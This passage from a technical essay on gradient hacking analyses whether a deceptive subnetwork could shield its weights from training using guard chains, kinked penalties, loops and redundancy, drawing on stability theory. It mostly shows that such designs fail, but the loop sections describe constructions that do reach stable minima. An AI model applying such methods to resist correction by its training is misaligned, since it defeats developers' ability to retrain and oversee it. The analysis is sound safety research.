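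A third guard of the same kind, protecting d, would extend this to roughly 18 billion time units. The lifetimes grow very fast because each extra guard responds only to the square of an already tiny displacement. In this model, the regress argument is correct about how training ends, but training might never run long enough to reach that point.

Gao considered this possibility for large models in *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*. Developers often stop training these models before they converge, because continuing is not the most efficient use of computing power. A gradient hacker might therefore still be influencing a model when training stops, even if the model would eventually have settled somewhere harmless. Ngo was also concerned about temporary effects, which he thought might last until a model was capable enough to misbehave in other ways, or until its developers deployed it.

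These lifetimes depend on generous assumptions, the most important being that the reference cannot change. Suppose instead that the single guard compares w with a stored value r, which starts at 0 and is also a trainable weight. The penalty is then ½c²(w − r)². The base loss pushes w upwards, the penalty pulls r after it, and both weights move towards 1 at about half the speed of an unguarded weight, covering 95% of the distance in about 6 time units. The strength c falls by less than 0.01 in the process, so a second guard on c would barely respond, and protecting r would require a separate guard.

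The number of weights in the guard also matters. If the guard's strength is the product of five equal weights in series, each starts at about 1.25, and the product is 3, as before. Training lowers all five at once, so when w is 0.1, their product shrinks about 29 times as fast as a single weight of 3 would. A long, elaborate checking mechanism could therefore be easier to disable than a short one.

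The optimiser can remove most of the remaining delay. Adam, a variant of gradient descent widely used for language models, divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. A tiny gradient that always points the same way can then produce steps almost as large as a big one. In the model with two guards, d has exactly this kind of gradient. If each step came close to the full learning rate of 0.01, d would fall from 3 to 0 in about 300 steps, compared with 2.2 million under plain gradient descent. (Noise in training also wears guards down.)

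### Why no finite chain comes to rest

The failure of these models does not depend on the particular numbers or on stopping at two guards. Take a chain of n guards with strengths c₁ to cₙ. The first protects w, and each of the others protects the strength of the guard before it. With B(w) as the base loss and r₀ to rₙ₋₁ as the reference values, the loss is

L = B(w) + ½c₁²(w − r₀)² + ½c₂²(c₁ − r₁)² + … + ½cₙ²(cₙ₋₁ − rₙ₋₁)².

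The chain is intact if none of the strengths is zero. The claim is that an intact chain can be at a stationary point only if the slope of the base loss is zero there. The proof is by induction, which means showing that the claim is true with no guards and that adding a guard never makes it false.

With no guards, the loss is just B(w), so a stationary point is by definition a point where the base loss has no slope.

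Suppose the claim is true for every chain of n − 1 guards, and consider a stationary point of an intact chain of n. The strength cₙ appears only in the last term, so its partial derivative is cₙ(cₙ₋₁ − rₙ₋₁)². Since this must be zero and cₙ is not, cₙ₋₁ must equal its reference value rₙ₋₁. The derivative of the last term with respect to cₙ₋₁, which is cₙ²(cₙ₋₁ − rₙ₋₁), is then also zero. The last guard therefore contributes nothing to the gradient for the other weights, so they must be at a stationary point of the shorter chain. By assumption, this is possible only where the base loss is flat in w.

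Repeating the same step all the way down the chain shows that w must also equal its reference value, r₀. An intact chain can therefore rest only if the base loss was already flat at the value the guards were protecting.

The proof doesn't depend on the squares in the formula. It works for any smooth penalty that is never negative and is scaled by the guard's strength. It also works if the references are trainable, although r₀ can then move. In the model with the trainable reference, w and r settle at 1 while c stays close to 3, so the guard is still in place but now protects the value that training was pushing toward.

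The argument depends on smoothness, however. Suppose the penalty is c|w|, which has a sharp corner at w = 0, and c is 3. Moving w slightly away from 0 in either direction raises the loss, because the penalty rises three times as fast as the base loss falls. The weight therefore stays at exactly 0, where the penalty is zero and the loss has zero slope with respect to c. Under gradient flow, this single guard lasts indefinitely without another guard to protect it. Ordinary networks contain such corners, since a ReLU has one where its total input is zero.

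This exception closes the regress by creating a local minimum, but the minimum is weak because c can change without affecting the loss while w is at 0. The exception also depends on infinitely small steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, w keeps jumping across 0, and the small penalty after each jump lowers c. After roughly 16,000 steps, c has fallen from 3 to 1 and the penalty is too weak to hold w. Halving the learning rate would make the guard last about four times as many steps.

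The proof fits into a classification from Gao's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, which argues that every gradient hacker must settle at a local minimum of the loss, exploit a weakness that keeps the optimiser from reaching one, or change the loss itself. Changing the loss is mainly possible in reinforcement learning, where a model's actions influence its later training data. A finite chain of smooth guards on a sloping base loss is not at a local minimum and does not change the loss, so it can last only if the optimiser is slow or training stops early.

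### Putting the number 2 back

A guard can work without a separate strength that training could reduce if the guarded weights supply a number that the network's ordinary work depends on. Suppose a useful calculation involves multiplying by 2. The network could instead multiply by the sum of the guarded weights divided by a constant n, fixed at half their original sum. If training then changed the guarded weights, the multiplication would go wrong and the network would perform worse.

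The obvious weakness is that training could put the plain number 2 back in. The network would then no longer need the guarded weights for the multiplication, so training could change them freely. A general bias in training towards simpler networks might cause this swap over time, but no such bias is necessary if the base loss has a slope.

Suppose a single guarded weight v starts at 10, and n is 5. The base loss is ½v², which pushes v towards 0. Any error in the multiplier adds 1,250 times its square to the loss. If the multiplier comes only from v/5, this penalty guards v strongly, and v settles at about 9.9.

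Suppose the network also adds a trainable constant b, starting at 0, to the multiplier. The multiplier is then v/5 + b, and training can keep it at 2 by raising b by 0.2 whenever v falls by 1. The multiplier's error stays tiny throughout. An untied weight would cover 95% of the distance to 0 in 3.0 time units, and the tied one takes 3.1. By the end, v is 0 and b is 2, so a plain number again supplies the whole multiplier.

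A harsher penalty for errors would not help, because it would only keep training closer to the combinations of v and b that keep the multiplier right. The network does not need a spare constant like b either. If n is itself a weight, v and n can shrink together with their ratio fixed at 2, and v covers the same distance in 3.7 time units.

This is the simplest path around the ridge. With b and n held fixed, changing v makes the output worse, as Hubinger's argument requires. The protection disappears when another weight can change at the same time to compensate. To prevent this, the network could contain no such weight, even in the parts that use the multiplied result, because one of those parts could correct for a wrong multiplier just as easily.

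### A model with perfect loss

Hubinger replied to Ngo that a deceptive model would already have more or less perfect loss. He was disputing the premise that a guard is harming the output, and his case is exactly the exception in the proof about finite chains. When the base loss is flat, the point where w is at its reference value and c is 3 is stationary, and so is any longer chain in which every weight is at its reference value.

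The guard still pulls w back after a random disturbance, but nothing pulls c back, because at the reference value of w the loss is the same whether c is 3, 2 or 0.1. Another guard could hold c in place, but its own strength would be free to drift. The regress therefore continues, except that random drift, rather than a slope, now threatens the last guard.

Training's general bias towards some kinds of network, which Hubinger acknowledged in the comment quoted in *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, also acts on the guard. Weight decay, for example, shrinks every weight in proportion to its size. If the decay rate is 0.01 per time unit, c falls from 3 to 1 in about 110 time units, even if the guarded weight never leaves its reference value and the guard never harms the output.

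Weight decay also removes the exception in the proof. It adds 0.01cₙ to the partial derivative for the last strength in a chain. The derivative is then cₙ multiplied by a number that is always at least 0.01, so it can be zero only if cₙ is zero. No finite chain of this kind can come to rest intact, even on a perfectly flat base loss. The long lifetimes from the earlier models disappear too, since decay alone would reduce d from 3 to 0.3 in about 230 time units.

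A network could in principle cancel weight decay if its outputs improved by just the right amount as each strength grew. But a stronger guard can improve the outputs only if there is loss left to remove, and a network with perfect loss has none.

The harder tasks Ngo mentioned would give the base loss a new slope. If it matches the slope in the single-guard model, the guard holds w near its reference value for a while but is gone within about 35 time units. Perfect loss can therefore explain why a guard survives while nothing pushes the guarded weights to change. It gives much less reason to expect the guard to resist such a push, which was its purpose. Hubinger could still reply that his model only needs to last until its developers inspect it, and that a short period with little pressure might be enough.

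### Guards that do not consist entirely of weights

The remaining premise, that any further guard also consists of weights, is not strictly true. Networks also contain fixed operations, such as adding and multiplying, that training cannot change. If a guard could rely on these for its most vulnerable parts, it would have less to protect.

Gao looked for an arrangement of this kind because neither stop-gradients nor a second use for the enforcement mechanism seemed likely to protect it. The best candidate in *Obstacles to gradient hacking* is an attention layer, a standard component of language models. It compares a list of numbers called a query with other lists called keys. Each key comes with a value, and the more closely the key matches the query, the more of that value the layer passes on.

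In Gao's arrangement, the query is the malicious subnetwork's answer, the key is the target for that answer, and the value is the honest subnetwork's output. A poor answer weakens the honest output, and the comparison uses no trainable weights. The same arrangement could serve as a guard if the query were a measurement of the guarded weights' current behaviour and the key were the reference. The layer would have to scale queries and keys to the same length, so that only their directions mattered. Gao noted that the attention layers in common use do not do this, and that the method would not work reliably in other architectures.

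It also protects only the comparison. An attention layer normally produces its queries and keys by multiplying its inputs by trainable weights. Training could change those weights until the query and key always pointed in the same direction, whatever happened to the guarded weights. The fixed comparison would then always produce a perfect match.

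## When a set of weights stays put: minima, saddles and plateaus

Training constantly disturbs the weights a little, so a guard needs a point where the gradient is zero and the weights stay nearby after a nudge. Mathematicians call such a point stable. *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems* (Absil and Kurdyka, 2006) uses the standard definition, in which a stationary point is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that gradient flow starting within δ of the point always stays within ε of it. The point is asymptotically stable if the weights also eventually return to it.

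Four simple losses in two weights, w and c, show the main possibilities. Each has a stationary point at w = c = 0.

| Loss | Kind of point | After a small nudge to both weights |
|---|---|---|
| w² + c² | Strict local minimum | Both return to 0 |
| w² | Weak local minimum | w returns, c stays where the nudge left it |
| w² − c² | Saddle | w returns, c moves further and further away |
| 0 everywhere | Plateau | Both stay where the nudge left them |

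The categories overlap, since the floor of the weak minimum is also a plateau in c. All of these points except the saddle are stable, but only the strict minimum is asymptotically stable.

A strict minimum is stable because gradient flow never raises the loss. On a small circle around the minimum, the lowest loss, m, is higher than the loss at the centre. Weights that start inside the circle with a loss below m can't cross it. Rauch points out in the lecture notes *Gradient Systems* that the argument doesn't require any curvature at the minimum. The loss w⁴ + c⁴ has a strict minimum at w = c = 0, even though all its second derivatives are zero there.

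A weak minimum has no such circle of higher ground, so its stability requires a different argument.

### The stability theorem

Absil and Kurdyka showed that if a loss is real analytic, a point is stable under gradient flow exactly when it is a local minimum, strict or weak. A loss is real analytic if, near every point, it equals its Taylor series around that point.

The proof uses an inequality that Stanisław Łojasiewicz discovered in the 1960s. By this inequality, the steepness of the loss close to the stationary point is at least k|L|^ρ, where L is the loss minus its value at that point, k is positive and ρ is less than 1. For example, if L = w², the steepness is 2|w|, which equals 2L^½.

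Suppose the point is a local minimum. As the weights move downhill, the loss falls by its steepness per unit of distance, so L^(1−ρ) falls by at least k(1 − ρ) per unit of distance. Since L^(1−ρ) cannot fall below zero, a path that starts at loss L₀ is no longer than L₀^(1−ρ)/(k(1 − ρ)). Starting closer to the minimum makes both L₀ and this bound smaller, so the weights stay nearby. For L = w², the bound equals the initial distance from zero.

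Suppose the point is not a local minimum. Then there are points arbitrarily close to it where L is below zero. Gradient flow from one of these can't settle nearby, because L starts below zero and keeps decreasing, while the inequality implies that L is zero at every nearby stationary point. The flow must eventually leave the neighbourhood.

The smooth models in the previous section are polynomials, so they are analytic. For any analytic network under gradient flow, the theorem resolves the central question about the regress by showing that a guard can withstand small disturbances indefinitely only at a local minimum of the loss over all the weights, including the guard's own.

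Smoothness alone is not enough, as Absil and Kurdyka showed with two counterexamples, both with derivatives of every order. The first is the loss e^(−1/w²) sin(1/w), set to 0 at w = 0. Its graph has infinitely many dips and ridges, which get smaller and closer together towards zero. A weight that starts near zero is trapped between two ridges, so zero is stable even though there are lower points arbitrarily close to it. Rauch warns that people commonly assume such a point must be unstable.

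The second counterexample is a local minimum that is not stable. It resembles a valley with infinitely many terraces on its sides. Weights that start slightly up one side reach a terrace before they reach the floor, then follow its gentle downward slope along the valley and never come back.

Neither example helps much in designing a guard. Both depend on ripples at infinitely many scales, which a finite network of ordinary components doesn't produce. Even in the first example, a nudged weight ends up in one of the dips, which is itself a local minimum.

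### Networks with corners, and steps of finite size

Adding, multiplying or composing analytic functions gives another analytic function. A network built from tanh, sigmoid, GELU or softmax therefore has an analytic loss when trained with squared error or cross-entropy. A ReLU network does not, because each ReLU has a corner. Max pooling and absolute-error losses also introduce corners.

These networks still belong to a well-behaved class. *Stochastic Subgradient Methods with Guaranteed Global Stability in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2023) explains that if every component of a network is "definable", so is its loss. Roughly, a function is definable if finitely many formulas of certain standard kinds can describe it, which rules out functions with infinitely many ripples.

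At a corner the loss has no single slope, so the subgradient method, the usual extension of gradient descent, uses any slope between those on the two sides. Josz and Lai (2022), in *Lyapunov stability of the subgradient method with constant step size*, asked when this method keeps weights near a point. They call a point stable if, for any ε, the weights always stay within ε of it when they start close enough and the step size is small enough. They studied semi-algebraic losses, which can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, and noted that their results extend to the wider definable class.

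Every stable point is a local minimum, and every strict local minimum is stable. A weak local minimum is stable under continuous flow but may be unstable under finite steps if the loss isn't smooth enough. If the gradient changes at a bounded rate, weak minima remain stable under sufficiently small steps.

So even with corners, the regress can close only at a local minimum. Corners create new local minima, but the weak ones may not survive real training.

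### A guard with a sharp corner

The kinked penalty mentioned earlier is a guard of this type. Its loss is

L = ½(w − 1)² + c|w|.

The slope is c − 1 just to the right of w = 0 and −(c + 1) just to the left, so gradient flow holds both weights still when c is greater than 1. Every point with w = 0 and c above 1 is a weak local minimum with a loss of ½, although the loss is 0 at w = 1 and c = 0.

With a finite learning rate η, w can't settle on the corner. From the right, a step moves it down by about η(c − 1), and from the left, a step moves it up by about η(c + 1). It keeps hopping around the interval from −η(c − 1) to η(c + 1) and covers the interval roughly evenly, so its average distance from zero is η(c² + 1)/2c. This is also the average rate at which c shrinks. By the chain rule, c² + 1 then shrinks at a rate of η(c² + 1), which is exponential decay. If c starts at c₀, it reaches 1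 after about

ln((c₀² + 1)/2)/η

time units. For c₀ = 3 and η = 0.01, this is 161 time units, or the 16,000 steps given earlier. (The model makes sense only while c is positive, since a negative c would turn the penalty into a reward.)

A stronger penalty helps surprisingly little, because it also makes w hop further. Starting c at 30 instead of 3 makes the guard last about 611 time units instead of 161. Adding a second kinked guard, d|c − 3| with d also starting at 3, makes it last roughly 1,000. The two smooth guards in the previous section lasted about 22,000. A kinked guard wears down through the hopping it causes, while a smooth one does so only when something else displaces the weight it protects.

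The learning-rate schedule matters more. Each step reduces the logarithm of c² + 1 by about η², the square of the learning rate, so a guard that starts at c = 3 fails when these squares add up to about 1.6. If the rate declines linearly from 0.01 to zero, the guard lasts through any run shorter than about 48,000 steps. If it declines as 0.01/k, where k is the step number, the squares never add up to more than 0.0002 and the guard lasts indefinitely.

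A tiny ReLU network has a minimum that wears away in the same manner. In *Sufficient conditions for instability of the subgradient method with constant step size* (Josz and Lai, 2022), the network is a single ReLU neuron with two incoming weights, x₁ and x₂, and an outgoing weight, x₃. Training fits it to two data points, with absolute error as the loss. Near the point (1, 1, 0), the loss is

1 + x₂(|x₃| − x₃) + x₁|x₃|.

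Here x₃ corresponds to w, and x₁ corresponds to c − 1, the margin by which the penalty outweighs the base loss. The point is a weak local minimum with a loss of 1, although other weights fit both data points perfectly. Each step reduces x₁ by the step size times |x₃|. Josz and Lai proved that, for all but finitely many step sizes, training that starts near the point almost always leaves its neighbourhood, even without noise. In five trials started extremely close to the point, the loss eventually settled around its global minimum.

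A kinked guard could survive finite steps if its minimum were strict, but that would require the loss to rise when c alone changed, even with w at 0. A coupling that affects the loss only through the penalty doesn't meet this requirement. The flat floor is also fragile because any other influence on c, such as weight decay, tilts it no matter how small the steps are.

### Why saddles do not hold a guard

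A saddle also has zero gradient, so weights placed exactly on one don't move. But for the loss w² − c², any displacement in c grows about sevenfold per time unit, so one of a millionth reaches 1 after about 7 time units.

Training can approach a saddle from some directions. Criscitiello and Rebjock (2024) showed in *Gradient flows and the Łojasiewicz inequality* that every saddle of an analytic loss has at least one path of gradient flow leading into it. In this example, the path is the line c = 0, and training that starts even slightly off the line misses the saddle.

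The same is true of every strict saddle, meaning one where the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. In 2016 Lee and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a small fixed step size avoids isolated strict saddles from almost all starting points, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero, as a line does in a plane. Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, extended this to almost every step size and to a method that chooses each step's size by trial. They also review how long escape takes. Plain gradient descent can need exponentially many steps to leave some regions near saddles, but with suitable random noise it needs only polynomially many.

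A non-strict saddle can hold weights more firmly than a strict one. The loss x³ has a non-strict saddle at zero, and gradient descent from a positive x creeps towards it but never gets past. If x is nudged to the negative side, it escapes slowly. Gradient flow takes about 330 time units to go from −0.001 to −1.

*Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg, 2025) proves that gradient flow also avoids many saddles of this kind from almost all starting points. One example is the saddle at x = y = z = 0 of ½(xyz − 1)², the loss for a chain of three weights whose product should be 1. All the second derivatives vanish there, so the surface is very flat nearby. If all three weights start at 0.001, escaping takes about 1,000 time units. Achour and colleagues conjecture that a technical condition in their theorem is unnecessary. Removing it would extend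 the theorem to many more saddles of linear networks.

For losses with corners, *Stochastic Subgradient Descent on a Generic Definable Function Converges to a Minimizer* (2021) gives a similar result. "Generic" refers to the loss after adding a small linear tilt. Almost every tilt leaves only finitely many stationary points, so it also removes flat floors like the kinked guard's.

A guard at a saddle could therefore delay training, perhaps for a long time if the saddle is very flat. But nothing would return the guard to the saddle after a nudge in the wrong direction, and the noise in ordinary training nudges it often.

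### Gao's three cases

In *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, Gao calls the three kinds of gradient hacker described earlier convergent, nonconvergent and nonstationary.

A convergent gradient hacker settles at a local minimum of the training loss that also serves its own objective. Gao's post describes a hypothetical loss with two local minima. At one, the model always behaves well and the loss is 0. At the other, the model behaves well 99% of the time but does something extremely dangerous the rest of the time, and the loss is 0.1. Training that reached the second minimum would stay there.

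Even a global minimum might be unsafe. Gao describes an image classifier that recognises handwritten digits perfectly but also checks each image for the factors of a famous, very large number. If it found them, it would output a plan for a catastrophe. No training image contains the factors, so the loss is the same with or without the check. The extra behaviour therefore lies on a plateau, and training neither removes it nor holds it in place.

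A nonconvergent gradient hacker exploits something that keeps training from reaching a local minimum. Gao's candidates include badly behaved losses, many saddles, unsuitable learning rates and regions where training is extremely slow. The finite chains of smooth guards belong in this category.

Numerical rounding, another of Gao's candidates, can stop one of those chains from failing. Near 3, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart. In the chain of three smooth guards, the strength of the third should shrink by only about 4 × 10⁻¹³ per step at a learning rate of 0.01, so the computer rounds it back to 3 every time. Under plain gradient descent, this chain therefore never fails, although it should have failed after 18 billion time units and the exact loss has no minimum there. With only two guards, the relevant change is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per step, just large enough to register.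 Adam would remove much of this protection by enlarging the tiny steps.

A nonstationary gradient hacker changes the loss. This can happen in reinforcement learning and in continual learning, where a model keeps training on new material. In one of Gao's examples, a model writes jokes that people repost online. The jokes enter its next batch of training data and lead it to write more of them. The stability theorem assumes a fixed loss, so these cases do not contradict it.

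### The Larsen and Kwa challenge

Thomas Larsen and Thomas Kwa stated their problem in *Challenge* precisely enough to compare it with these results. Training follows gradient flow on the mean squared error. A network, a data set and a particular weight setting θ_g together count as a gradient hacker if they meet these conditions:

1. Some other weight setting has a lower loss than θ_g.
2. There is a small ball around θ_g such that, from every starting point in it,
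   - (a) training converges to θ_g, and
   - (b) some of the network's activations, averaged over the data, equal the gradient of the loss at the starting point.

Without the first condition, a network that simply trained to the best possible answer could qualify. Condition 2a reflects Larsen and Kwa's intuition that a gradient hacker aims for a particular point and chooses its outputs so that the gradient leads there. Without this condition, θ_g could just be a point where training happened to pause.

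Condition 2a already implies that θ_g is a strict local minimum. Gradient flow lowers the loss whenever it moves, and every path that starts in the ball ends at θ_g, so every other point in the ball has a higher loss. A successful answer would show that a network can compute its own gradient at a poor local minimum, but it could not show the regress closing anywhere else.

An ordinary ReLU network cannot meet condition 2a. Scaling a neuron's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, so no weight setting is a strict minimum. The network in the challenge might avoid this because it reads its own weights, so rescaling them changes its input.

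John Wentworth, who gave the first answer, started with a network and data set that have a poor local minimum, then added the disconnected gradient-estimating layer described earlier. When another commenter objected that training would not restore that layer's weights, Wentworth suggested hardcoding them. Larsen had already excluded a disconnected layer by requiring a fully connected network. He also proposed that every connection should be able to take any value between −1 and 1, which would rule out hardcoding.

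James Payor offered what he called a troll example, a fully connected network whose weights and biases are all zero. With several layers, most of the weights have zero gradient because the signal has to pass through other zeros. Larsen replied that, for most data sets, the weights wouldn't return to zero if disturbed. The product xyz shows why, since it is flat at zero but has a saddle there.

The problem is difficult because it combines conditions 2a and 2b. A guard does not need to meet 2b, because it only has to compare the guarded weights with a reference.

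### Poor local minima in wide networks

Gao suspected that training would rarely get stuck in a very poor local minimum, partly because such minima become rarer as the number of weights grows. Recent results suggest that poor minima can exist at any width but that slightly wider networks often avoid them.

Most of these results come from teacher–student experiments, in which one network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A student at least as wide as the teacher can reach zero loss, so any local minimum with a positive loss is worse than the global minimum.

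Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, constructed a teacher with two inputs and three ReLU neurons. They gave computer-checked proofs that a student of any width of three or more has a poor local minimum. This minimum is strict at width three, ignoring neuron rescaling, and flat at greater widths, because one neuron can be split into several without changing the output.

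Adding a trainable linear connection from the input straight to the output removed these minima, but adding width did not. The proof covers students with non-negative output weights and a class of teachers that includes this one. Zimmermann and colleagues leave open whether such connections have the same effect in deep networks.

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, measured how often training reaches poor minima. Their teacher network had 17 ReLU neurons, and they ran gradient flow from 10,000 random starting points for each student width.

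| Student neurons | Runs reaching the global minimum |
|---|---|
| 17 | 13.1% |
| 18 | 59.3% |
| 19 | 99.6% |

In the poor minima, a few student neurons point away from the teacher neurons they should match, and the others adjust to cancel most of the resulting error, so turning a misdirected neuron back slightly would not reduce the loss. Adding one neuron eliminated the minima with a single misdirected neuron, but some with two or more remained. The benefit also depended on the training method. In a separate comparison, plain gradient descent with 19 neurons reached the global minimum in 77.5% of runs, compared with 99.5% when training also adjusted the output weights.

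For still smaller networks, *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves that training from almost every starting point finds the global solution in its setting. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) covers a much broader range of designs and proves that every stationary point outside a set of measure zero is a global minimum. The paper notes that training may still approach a bad stationary point inside that set.

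A network with a single squared neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose its output is au²x² and the right answer is x², so the loss is proportional to (au² − 1)². The only stationary points are the perfect solutions, where au² = 1, and the line u = 0. Every point on that line with a negative a is a weak local minimum. Gradient flow keeps u² − 2a² constant, so if a starts at −1 and u at 0.5, a ends at about −0.94 and u at 0. If u starts at 2 instead, a crosses zero and training reaches a perfect solution. Training therefore reaches the poor minima from a whole region of starting points, even though the line they lie on has zero area.

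*Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) proves that such minima exist in networks of this type at any width, again with a region of positive measure leading to them. But if the network is wide enough, each of these minima is connected to lower loss by a path along which the loss never increases. In the single-neuron example, increasing a past zero while u stays at 0 leaves the loss unchanged, and any small change in u then lowers it. Gradient flow does not follow the flat part of this path, but random drift can.

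These findings only partly support Gao's suspicion. They come mainly from small networks with one hidden layer and artificial data, and they provide little evidence about deep language models. The success rates also describe training from random starting points, so they suggest that a guard is unlikely to arise by accident at a poor minimum in a slightly wider network, but they don't rule out one that a designer places there. The single-neuron example works like a guard, because a negative a holds u at 0, but nothing holds a itself in place.

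## Guards that check each other and guards that are duplicated

A chain of guards fails from its unprotected end. One proposal is to have the last guard protect an earlier one, which turns the chain into a loop with no unprotected end. Another, from the comments on Gao's and Ngo's posts, is to build two guards that can each do the whole job, so that if one is damaged, the other can still do it.

### A loop with a fixed reference

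Adding one more strength, d, turns the one-guard model into a loop. The guard with strength d penalises c for leaving 3, and the guard with strength c penalises d for leaving 3:

L = ½(w − 1)² + ½c²w² + ½d²(c − 3)² + ½c²(d − 3)².

Suppose w starts at 0, and c and d start at 3. As before, w rises to about 0.1 and pushes c down with a slope of 0.03. The penalty on c balances this push once c has fallen by about 0.0033. In the chain of two guards, d then wore away over about 22,000 time units. In the loop, the downward slope on d is still about 0.000033, but any fall in d is also penalized, and this penalty balances the slope once d has fallen by only 0.000004.

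Training therefore converges to about w = 0.1, c = 2.997 and d = 3, where the loss is about 0.45. The second derivatives there are about 10 for w and 9 for both c and d. The mixed derivatives are at most 0.6 in size, too small to create a downhill direction, so this point is a strict local minimum. The lowest possible loss is 0, at w = 1 and c = d = 0.

The regress can therefore close at a poor setting of the weights, but doing so creates a true local minimum, as the stability theorem requires. The proof about finite chains doesn't apply because it starts from a strength that appears only in its own penalty, whereas d appears in two penalties.

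This minimum is also sturdy. Any path from it to the best weights must pass through c = 1.5, where the loss is at least 5.4 whatever the values of w and d. Weight decay of 0.01 per time unit, which ruins every finite chain, only moves c to about 2.993 and d to about 2.997. Adam has no small, persistent gradient to amplify. The minimum therefore meets the condition set by the reviewer of *Gradient hacking* who thought lasting protection would need a fixed point or a way to correct itself.

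A second guard isn't necessary, because a single guard that penalises its own strength c for leaving 3, through the term ½c²(c − 3)², also settles at about c = 2.997. The design works because the 3 in the formula is a constant that training cannot change.

### A loop with a trainable reference

In a network, the 3 would probably be a weight too. Let both guards use the same stored value r, which starts at 3:

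L = ½(w − 1)² + ½c²w² + ½d²(c − r)² + ½c²(d − r)².

The two penalties on the guards now depend only on the differences c − r and d − r, so both stay at zero if c, d and r all fall by the same amount. A smaller c does less harm to the output, so training lowers all three weights together. The push of 0.03 on c spreads across the three weights, and each falls at about 0.01 per time unit.

After 50 time units, all three are near 2.3 and w is about 0.16. After 80, they are between 1.4 and 1.5, and w is about a third. The guarded weight has covered 95% of the distance to 1 after a little over 90 time units. A single unprotected guard lasts about 35, so the loop lasts less than three times as long. If each guard has its own trainable reference, the design lasts only about 65 time units, because training then has to move only c and its reference.

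A second copy of the guarded weights has the same weakness as a stored number, since training can change both copies together. More copies don't help if each check only compares one trainable value with another, because shifting every value by the same amount still passes every check. The design has to tie at least one value to a constant.

### What an ordinary architecture fixes

Gao reached a similar conclusion in *Obstacles to gradient hacking* and looked for help from structure hard-coded into the architecture. Such a design can use only what the architecture happens to provide.

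Ordinary architectures provide some constants that can serve as references. A normalisation layer rescales a list of activations so that their mean square is 1, before any trainable scaling. An attention layer gives different positions weights that add up to 1. Many attention layers also divide their scores by the square root of the key length, which is 8 if each key has 64 numbers. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output with a fixed weight of 1. Arithmetic can also supply a reference, since 0 and 1 are the only numbers equal to their own squares.

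A reference of 1 is too small for the two-guard loop. If 1 replaces 3 in the formula, the penalties are too weak to resist the push on c, and training drives c to 0. Using nine loops solves this. If each contains a guard on w with a strength of 1, their combined stiffness is 9, w settles near 0.1, and each strength settles near 0.99. This is again a strict local minimum, so the size of the available constants is not a serious obstacle.

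Getting a constant to the comparison is harder. If the network makes its 3 by multiplying a fixed 1 by a trainable weight, that weight is r, and the loop slides as before. The other side of the comparison has the same problem, because the network must turn c into an activation before comparing it with anything. Suppose the activation is αc, where α is a trainable weight that starts at 1. The penalty then keeps αc near 3, but training can lower c while raising α. At the start, c falls at about 0.027 per time unit, nine-tenths of its unguarded speed.

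The loop would therefore have to protect α as well, and measuring α would require further connections with their own weights. The constants in the formula work only if the whole path from each weight to its comparison is fixed. Gao's proposed use of attention has the same problem.

### Two guards that each suffice

A commenter on both Gao's and Ngo's posts proposed a way to do without a fixed reference. Suppose two separate parts of the network can each make it fail under the same condition. Disabling only one leaves the network failing just as badly. The partial derivatives for the weights in both parts should therefore be close to zero, so training should leave those weights alone.

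In response to the objection that gradient descent changes many weights at once, the commenter said that a weight still gets no update if changing it alone would not affect the loss. Someone in the discussion of Gao's post then asked what the commenter thought the gradient of min(x, y) was. Suppose the output is the smaller of x and y, and the loss falls as the output rises. When x and y are equal, raising either one alone does not reduce the loss. But min(x, y) has a corner there, and training software handles ties by giving the gradient to one value or splitting it between them. As soon as one value is smaller, it gets the whole gradient, so the two rise together at about half the normal speed.

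For a smooth loss the commenter is right about the exact point, but this gives little protection. Let a and b be two switches, each running from 0 for off to 1 for fully on, and let the loss from failure be

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

With both switches fully on, the loss is 1 and both partial derivatives are zero (the derivative for a is 1 − b). But the loss falls to 0.99 if both switches drop to 0.9, so the point is a saddle. If both start just 0.001 short of fully on, the gap grows by a factor of about 2.7 per time unit, and both are off after about 7 time units. If only one starts short, it takes slightly longer.

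Duplication also gives no protection where a graded guard would normally operate. When both switches are at 0.1, the slope on each is 0.9, almost as large as on a single guard. Duplication brings these slopes close to zero only when the network is failing almost completely.

Duplicating the guard in the one-guard model gives no shielding. If two guards, each with a strength of 3, add their penalties on w, their combined stiffness is 18 and they behave exactly like one guard with a strength of about 4.24. They last about 105 time units instead of 35 because the combined guard is stiffer, and strengthening the original guard would do the same.

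One commenter on *Thoughts on gradient hacking* suggested that training could occasionally use methods that rely on second derivatives, such as Newton's method, to find mechanisms that gradient descent misses. Second derivatives reveal the downhill direction in the two-switch example, but plain Newton's method looks for any point with zero gradient, and here its first step would return both switches to fully on. The developers would need a version designed to move away from saddles.

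### A dedicated combining part

Gao gave a proof against a general version of the redundancy idea. Suppose two copies of a subnetwork produce f₁ and f₂, and a function C combines them into an output. Gao assumed that C is continuous, and differentiable except at a countable set of points. To protect both copies whenever they agree, C must have zero partial derivatives wherever f₁ = f₂.

Now let both copies produce the same number x, and call the combined output g(x) = C(x, x). Both arguments of C change at the same rate as x, so the derivative of g is the sum of the two partial derivatives. Both are zero for every x, so g is constant. A combining function that protects the copies in this way therefore gives the same output whatever value they agree on, and cannot pass on what they compute.

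The average (f₁ + f₂)/2 passes on the copies' common value, but each copy gets half the slope. The squared difference (f₁ − f₂)² gives neither copy a slope when they agree, but it is then always zero, so it can detect disagreement but something else has to carry the shared value.

Suppose a design combines the average with the alarm. The base loss is ½(m − 1)², where m is the average, and the alarm adds ½K(f₁ − f₂)². If both copies start at 0, they move towards 1 together and cover 95% of the distance in about 6 time units, twice as long as one unprotected weight takes. The value of K makes no difference because the copies never disagree. Replacing the alarm with K|f₁ − f₂| doesn't stop them either. This version has a corner along the whole line f₁ = f₂, so it falls outside Gao's assumptions.

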